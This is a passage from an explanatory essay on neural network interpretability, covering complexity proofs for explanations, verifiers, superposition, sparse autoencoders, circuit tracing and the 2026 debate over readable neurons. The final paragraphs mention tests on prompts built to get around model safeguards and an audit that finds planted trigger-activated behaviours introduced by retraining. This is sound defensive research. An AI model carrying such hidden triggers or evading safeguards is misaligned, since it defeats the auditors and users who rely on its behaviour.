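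The last row doesn't fit the common belief, since linear models do no better than networks. Counting a linear model's approvals means counting the combinations of weights that reach the cut-off, and no known fast method gives the exact number when the weights are long and irregular. But Barceló and colleagues also show that the count is quick for a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, as in the loan score, and that a computer can approximate it closely for any linear model. Under the usual assumptions, neither is true of networks.

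### A puzzle inside a network

Networks are hard to explain because neurons can do logic. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which the XOR network used, computes "x1 and x2". These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so a network can encode any problem that a formula can express.

The proof for the smallest change uses an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. In a museum version of the problem, corridors meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The task is to watch all the corridors with as few guards as possible.

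A small network can represent the museum. It has one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 otherwise. For a corridor between junctions a and b, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b) outputs 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up these values and outputs "yes" if the total is 0. With no guards, the output is "no", and the smallest change to the inputs that flips it is the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. A fast way to find the smallest change in every network would therefore quickly solve the puzzle for every museum, and with it every other problem in NP.

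Yet a person can read this network easily. Its inputs have names, it has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron means "nobody is watching this corridor". Even with readable features, the question is hard because the corridors share junctions, so each guard affects several neurons at once.

### Six layers and 36 layers

Because a few layers are enough to make all these questions hard, the ordinary complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore turned to parameterized complexity, which treats one quantity as small, in this case the number of changes allowed. If the museum has at most k guards, a computer can solve the puzzle in about 2ᵏ steps for each unit of the museum's size. With ten guards, that is roughly a thousand steps per unit, which is manageable even for a large museum. Researchers believe no comparable method exists for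 some other NP-complete problems, such as finding k people in a crowd who all know each other.

On this finer scale, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. More generally, it is harder with 9t + 27 layers than with 3t + 3, for any positive whole number t. The proof limits the number of digits in each weight and assumes that the classes in a particular complexity hierarchy are all different. The result gives some support to the idea that depth makes networks harder to explain, but it only separates networks with large differences in depth, and not, for example, six layers from twelve.

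### Two linear models are enough

Explanations that are easy to compute for one linear model can become hard to compute when only a few are combined. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* for ensembles, which combine the answers of several simpler models by a vote. They found that with just two linear models, it is intractable to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change to the input that changes the answer. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a network.

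The result for two models rests on another puzzle, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up exactly to a target. For example, the numbers could be 5, 9, 14 and 20 and the target 23. Each input determines whether one number is included in the total. One linear model accepts totals of at least 23, and another accepts totals of at most 23. Each model is trivial to explain alone. Both accept only when the total is exactly 23, so finding an input that both accept means solving the puzzle (here, by choosing 9 and 14). The puzzle is hard only when there are many numbers with many digits, because a computer can tabulate every possible total when the numbers are small.

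A pair of linear models joined by a vote is in effect a tiny network with two hidden neurons. It has named inputs, visible weights, no learned features and almost no depth, so the proof that it is hard to explain is strong evidence that non-linear combination is itself an obstacle. Large ensembles remain intractable even when every member is tiny, and Bassan and colleagues conclude that the aggregation itself is responsible.

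Trees behave differently because an applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, so a computer can go through all the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is practical to check, but 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. With a small, fixed number of trees, checking a reason, finding the smallest change, counting completions and computing Shapley values all stay tractable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. Large forests fall into the same complexity classes as networks on the questions in the table, so these proofs group networks with other models that combine many parts.

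Even some models that people consider transparent belong in that group. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) proved that finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped is intractable for collections of if-then rules, even when every rule is short. The same task is easy for a single decision tree. Limiting the number of rules makes the problem tractable. A rule set is also a combination, because many overlapping rules can apply to the same person.

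### Which combinations cause the difficulty

In an additive network, each input has its own curve, so a computer can work out how far each input could lower the score and rank the inputs as it would for a linear model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, from February 2026, shows that this makes the smallest sufficient reason practical to compute. The number of checks grows no faster than the number of inputs.

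In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive networks in which small groups of inputs can interact. They proved that even when the size of each group is limited, finding the smallest sufficient reason can be as hard as for an unrestricted network. The problem becomes tractable again if the groups overlap so little that the inputs fall into small, separate clusters. The difficulty therefore comes from interactions that link many inputs together, not from the network's learned, non-linear curves.

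### Explaining the whole model

The results above concern single decisions. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values are enough to determine the decision for every possible input. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, meaning ones from which no feature can be removed, but a model whose output varies has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of every feature that can change the decision for at least one input.

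This set is an exact version of the list that a network lacks. A computer can find it quickly for trees. For networks the problem is coNP-complete, which is easier than finding the smallest reason for one decision. It is also coNP-complete for linear models, so adding hidden layers does not change the complexity class.

A linear model's weights are visible, but they don't always show which features affect its decisions. Suppose the bank adds half a point to the loan score for long-standing customers. If the other features give whole-number totals and approval starts at 3, the extra half point never changes a decision, even though the feature's weight isn't zero. With hundreds of irregular weights, finding out whether a small one ever matters means checking whether the others can add up to a total just below the cut-off, which is subset sum again.

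Listing the features that can change a network's decision would take one computationally hard check per feature. The list could be useful for a table with 46 columns. For photographs, nearly every pixel probably changes the decision for some picture, so the list would include almost every pixel and a reader would learn very little from it.

### Finding circuits with guarantees

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the smallest circuit in a network that produces a given behaviour is computationally intractable in its naive form. Researchers therefore look for circuits that are small in some weaker sense, and which sense they choose can affect what they find.

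*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network with six components whose outputs are combined by XOR. One component computes x2, two compute x1, two compute "x1 XOR x2", and the last always gives 0, so the network outputs x2. The component that computes x2 is a complete circuit on its own. But a search could also return one copy of x1 with one copy of "x1 XOR x2", because the two x1 terms cancel. Removing either component breaks this circuit, so it passes a reasonable test of minimality, even though it suggests that the network computes x2 in a more roundabout way.

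Weaker kinds of minimality need fewer checks. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size if a circuit only has to contain one essential component, but with Hadad and colleagues' method it can grow with the square of the size if every component has to be essential. They also used automated proof to ensure that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a range of inputs. On standard test networks for vision, tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits found in the usual way, from samples, disagree with the network.

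### What computing time leaves out

The proofs concern worst cases, so they show that some networks encode hard puzzles but not that training produces such networks. The early bounds on linear regions had the same weakness. The proofs' restriction to yes-or-no inputs is a smaller weakness, because the 2025 work on ensembles extends its findings to numerical inputs.

The quick methods for trees are also quick only relative to the tree's size. The tree for the parity of 20 inputs has about a million branches, while the XOR network can compute the same function when extended to 20 hidden neurons. The tree is in the easier class partly because every case was already worked out when the tree was built.

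A fast computation also doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the result, and the museum network shows that questions about a readable model can be hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a comparison between a formal measure and a subjective idea, and don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. The comparison mostly supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain, but it measures only one part of the problem, which is how much computation it takes to get a guaranteed answer.

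### How far solvers reach

Real networks might still be easier than the worst case, and programs called verifiers offer a way to test this. Given a network, an input and a range of allowed changes, a verifier tries either to prove that no change in the range flips the output or to find one that does. It calculates limits on each neuron's output. If those limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off, and repeats.

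A program computes a guaranteed explanation by going through the inputs one at a time and using the verifier to check whether each can vary along with those already allowed to vary. The inputs that must stay fixed form the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines such an explanation as minimal if no single input can be dropped. A minimal explanation is easier to find than the smallest possible one.

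De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed verified explanations for image networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million weights. The largest networks were specially trained to be easier to verify. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the standard method took an average of over seven hours per picture across three pictures. It kept about 731 of the 1,024 pixels in the explanation, in every case because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found a change that flipped the output. The guarantee also covered only changes of at most 16 brightness steps out of 255.

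They then relaxed the definition so that undecided pixels formed a separate group. This cut the time to about 1.8 hours and gave a more useful explanation. It was about as large, but the verifier now found changes that flipped the output for 467 of its pixels, leaving 266 undecided. Verifiers still cannot handle most networks in use. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that they "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

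Networks with a restricted structure are easier to explain. Refaeli and colleagues computed the smallest reasons for additive networks whose interactions stayed within small clusters. On a set of German credit records, these reasons contained 31% of the features on average and took under four minutes each to compute. A standard search that drops one feature at a time kept 66% and took 51 minutes. Here too, the guarantee covered only limited changes to the inputs.

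A guaranteed explanation can still be too long to use. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting elements at once. In their hypothetical example, six conditions guarantee a loan approval, but two of them, income and debt-to-income ratio, correctly predict approval for 98% of the applicants who meet them. Many customers would probably prefer the shorter explanation. Finding the best such explanation is also intractable for networks, so Koriche and colleagues estimate one from samples, as LIME does, but require it to reproduce the model's output exactly for the case being explained. In their tests, cases that matched these explanations differed in output from the explained case less often than cases that matched LIME's.

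## From 2020: reading the features inside a network

Even a guaranteed explanation lists only inputs. To learn what a network computes from them, we have to examine its neurons, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with their family-tree network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, a much larger network trained on photographs. They studied its neurons one at a time and then examined the weights between them.

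### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

Their most thorough case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They generated pictures to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and the pictures contained curves, as did the photographs that activated it most. When they rotated those photographs, the neuron's activity fell and the neuron for the next angle became more active. Its incoming weights formed the shape of a curve, and later neurons used its output to detect circles and other curved things. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation and got neurons that behaved much like the learned ones.

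Some neurons had meanings nobody had expected. One family responds to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they had several unrelated meanings. One, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property, but the generated pictures showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that a reader can't consider separately.

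Olah and colleagues had seen a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into later neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They suggested that a network could represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that other features also use. They called this superposition.

### Three features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the suggestion into a precise hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a layer's activity as a point in a space with one coordinate per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. An active feature moves the point in its direction.

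In a layer with only two numbers, the point lies on a flat plane. Two features can have directions at right angles, and then neither affects the reading of the other. A third can't be at right angles to both, but three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later neuron uses the feature's two numbers as its weights and applies ReLU to the sum.

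| Active features | Layer's activity | Sums for A, B and C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active alone, the other two sums are wrong but negative, so ReLU removes the error completely. When A and B are both active, interference halves the reading for each. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer's values are the same as if none were active.

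The arrangement therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each is active in 5% of examples, independently of the others. Then exactly one is active in 13.5% of examples, and two or more in 0.7%. If each were active in half of the examples, two or more would be active together in 50% of them, and the layer would be nearly useless.

Small networks can learn arrangements like this on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained some to compress five features, of varying importance, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of examples, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for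 far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the conditions as far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

ReLU is essential for separating features that share the same numbers. In the simplest case, two features share one number, which equals the first feature minus the second. A ReLU on the number recovers the first, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second, unless both are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of readout becomes almost perfect as the features get rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variation. The non-linear functions that make it hard to see how features combine also let a network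 store more features in a layer than a linear readout could recover.

The two numbers are misleading when read separately. The second is positive for B, negative for C and unaffected by A. But a neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. If two features have directions along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both numbers respond to both features, even though there are only two features and they don't interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes two other ways a neuron can respond to several things, including through features that don't correspond to straight directions.

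Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far their results applied to real networks. They also had trouble defining the features that the network was supposed to be storing. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted this is slightly circular, and it also means nobody can list a network's features without imagining a bigger network.

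### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition explains the mixed neurons, the solution is to look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activity x of one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn x into a longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W₁x + b), and then to rebuild x from that list as W₂f. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original layer, and together the columns form the dictionary.
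3. Penalise both the error in the rebuilt x and the total size of f. As in the lasso, the second penalty makes most of the numbers exactly zero, so each x uses only a few dictionary entries.
4. For each entry, collect the texts that activate it most and write a description. A language model now usually does this.

This restores something like a selection stage, because every input gets a short list of active features. But the reader has to name the features, and the list describes only an approximation of the layer's activity. Suppose an autoencoder for the two-number layer has found A, B and C. It rebuilds (1, 0) perfectly. When A and B are both active, it assigns each half its true strength and rebuilds (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), so half the activity is missing.

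The activity that autoencoders fail to rebuild matters in large models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that replacing a single layer's activity in a language model with the rebuilt version usually made predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing, even with the best autoencoders of the time. Bushnaq thought people overlooked this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. A drop in prediction quality from an already good level is much harder to make up than an equal drop from a poor one.

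The dictionaries have faults of their own. One feature of the network may split into several entries, and a general entry may stop responding where a more specific one applies. For instance, an entry for French cities might be inactive for Paris because Paris has its own entry, and a reader relying on it would wrongly conclude that the text mentions no French city. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists duplicate entries, entries that never activate, and dictionaries that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from another random start. Breiman's lists of hepatitis measurements were unstable in a similar way.

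Good descriptions are weak evidence that a dictionary is right. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures. Similarly, probes on random copies of BERT had matched probes on the real model. A description can also fit an entry well even if the network never uses that entry. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change the entry and measure the effect on the output.

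The scores are unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied the usual scores, where language models both write and test the descriptions. For one small model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in one type of score, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores hardly changed from one set of texts to the next. But on three of the four types of score, the ten best entries on one random set of texts overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. An average score may therefore be safe to report even when the scores of individual entries are unreliable.

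### Circuit tracing

A dictionary for one layer does not show how its features produce those of the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. In the language models they study, each word piece has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Layers of neurons alternate with attention steps, and each one reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The method has six steps:

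1. Train a replacement for the layers of neurons. This *cross-layer transcoder* reads the stream at each layer, activates a few dictionary features and uses them to predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add.
2. Run one prompt through the model. Freeze the attention steps at the values they took, and add a correction wherever the transcoder was wrong, so that the output is exactly the model's own.
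3. Draw a graph in which the nodes are the word pieces, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it comes from, multiplied by a weight. Because of the freezing, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output.
5. Describe the remaining features and group similar ones.
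6. Change a feature inside the original model, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The dictionaries had between 300,000 and 10 million features for an 18-layer test model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's products at the time.

In one example, the prompt gives the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features for outputting its word's first letter in the right position, and all three lead to a feature for outputting "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that starts with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect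 that it mainly affects which words the attention steps take information from, which the method treats as fixed. The graph therefore shows what information moved between words but doesn't explain how the model selected those words.

Like the linear formula for one ReLU region, the graph reproduces the model exactly for one input but may not apply to others. The corrections also hide how much the transcoder misses. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word piece as the original model on only half of the test prompts, although the test left out prompts where the model was very confident. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model, the effects generally matched the graphs.

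The graphs are also large. About a hundred features are active for each word piece, and a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the weakest parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Even then, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples come from that quarter.

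### Neurons again

Ameisen and colleagues mentioned that their method would work with plain neurons instead of dictionary features. By the end of 2026, several groups were arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too early. The debate involves three separate questions: whether each neuron is readable, how many neurons the model needs for one answer, and whether people who have read the neurons can predict what the model will do with new text.

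Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made an early case for returning to neurons. They used pairs of sentence openings that need different verbs, such as "The athlete that the managers like" ("does") and "The athletes that the managers like" ("do"). They ranked the units inside Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on this choice, kept the top ones and fixed all others at their average values. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

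Earlier comparisons had found that such circuits needed far fewer dictionary features than neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that these comparisons used the layer's output rather than the neurons' own values. The layer computes this output by multiplying the neurons' values by another table of weights, which mixes them together, and then adds it to the stream. No non-linear function acts on the output numbers individually, so there is no reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. Using the neurons' own values instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

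For the ranking, Arora and colleagues also replaced Integrated Gradients with a method that holds the non-linear parts of the model fixed and needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons then preserved the model's choice almost perfectly, as well as the autoencoder features did. Neurons also need no second network and leave no reconstruction error. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons encoded the step from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer.

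### Is each neuron readable?

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the strongest claim about readability in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, including the car detector and the dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to read that combination of dog neurons as "car", but Cammarata says none do.

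Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than more unrelated things, as superposition would predict. For example, one neuron in a smaller version responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific kinds instead.

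A neuron in a current language model can have a positive or a negative value, and each side, or *pole*, can have its own meaning, so Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons in these models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Two projects from 2023 had found neurons much less interpretable. In one, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 points for interpretability. In the other, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

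Cammarata's rival explanation for mixed neurons is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably think its meanings were unrelated.

This example also shows why the 90% is hard to check. If a reader may connect two meanings through any plausible history, very few combinations count as unrelated. Cammarata says the figure depends on the chosen thresholds and on what counts as a single thing, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence than inventing a connection afterwards. In a stronger test, people would judge neurons and random mixtures of meanings without knowing which is which.

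Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a measure that depends less on such judgments. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its current activity, so they examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. To read the added numbers as words, they used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

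One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it made the output "John" more likely. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks as mixed as 4e:55, and an automatic description based on the texts that activated it had missed the name. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

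They also looked at two other objections to neurons. The first is that the meaning of the numbers changes from layer to layer, but a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still follow them.

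The case against mixed neurons is weaker for images. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in DINOv2, a more recent image network, that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Their method separates such meanings without an autoencoder by identifying which earlier neurons caused each activation. Suppose a neuron's input is 2 × fur + 2 × strings + 1 × background. The method can divide it into 2 × fur + 0.5 × background and 2 × strings + 0.5 × background. The two parts always add up to the original input, so the network's output doesn't change.

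Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a model whose neurons are readable. The residual stream has no neurons, and a large model has many more neurons than the stream has numbers, so the directions in which the neurons write must overlap. The 2026 results suggest that people may not need to untangle these directions to understand the neurons that read from the stream and write to it.

### How many neurons does one answer take?

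In November 2026, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons are divided into many groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each word piece. Separately for each word piece, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neurons to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 active in each layer. The model's training error rose by only 2.9%.

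They also grouped the situations in which a neuron matters, according to which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado, for instance, but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

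On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeating the measurement on 23 open models and allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In every family of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each word piece.

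| Family | Model size (weights) | Neurons needed per word piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also questions how typical the Goodfire model is. One of its experts is active for every word piece, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. Including it, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai found that 12% would have been enough with a better choice of neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar word pieces. The reply did not include this test for the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert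 depends much less on the word piece. Bushnaq's warning also applies to all these measurements, since a 2.9% rise in error could be a large loss for a good model.

Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons, while Gemma 3 needed 286,000, because the 200 only had to preserve a choice between two forms of a verb. All the other neurons stayed at their average values, so the circuit could leave out everything the paired sentences had in common. The 286,000 had to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text in general, with all the other neurons at zero. A person can study 200 neurons to answer a narrow question about one choice, but nobody can read 286,000 for every word piece, even if each has a clear one-line description. In Lipton's terms, such a model might be decomposable, but it would be far from simulatable.

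### Do the descriptions predict anything new?

A list of readable neurons is more useful if people can use it to predict what a model will do in untested situations. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions in three ways. First, another model used a neuron's description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time. However, the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from random text. Telling it from a passage about Utah would better test the description's precision.

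In the second test, they removed a neuron and put back the activity that a model had predicted for each word piece from the description alone. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is more demanding because it depends on what the neuron does for the model, so a description that only sounded right would fail. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces. The descriptions therefore predicted how single neurons respond to new inputs, although this test did not cover the model's answers.

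testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of texts could flatter all such results. People mainly want to understand models in order to anticipate strange or harmful behaviour, which ordinary text rarely provokes. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests a simple minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Van der Ben and colleagues' results give some support to this concern, because their scores for individual features changed even between two general collections of web text.

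In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons they chose for their meanings detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

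They also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had introduced, including some that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Finding such a behaviour in the weights, without knowing the trigger, comes closer to what testingthewaters asks for than describing how neurons respond to ordinary text. But in these cases researchers had planted the behaviour and had the original model for comparison, two advantages that an auditor who receives only a finished model lacks.
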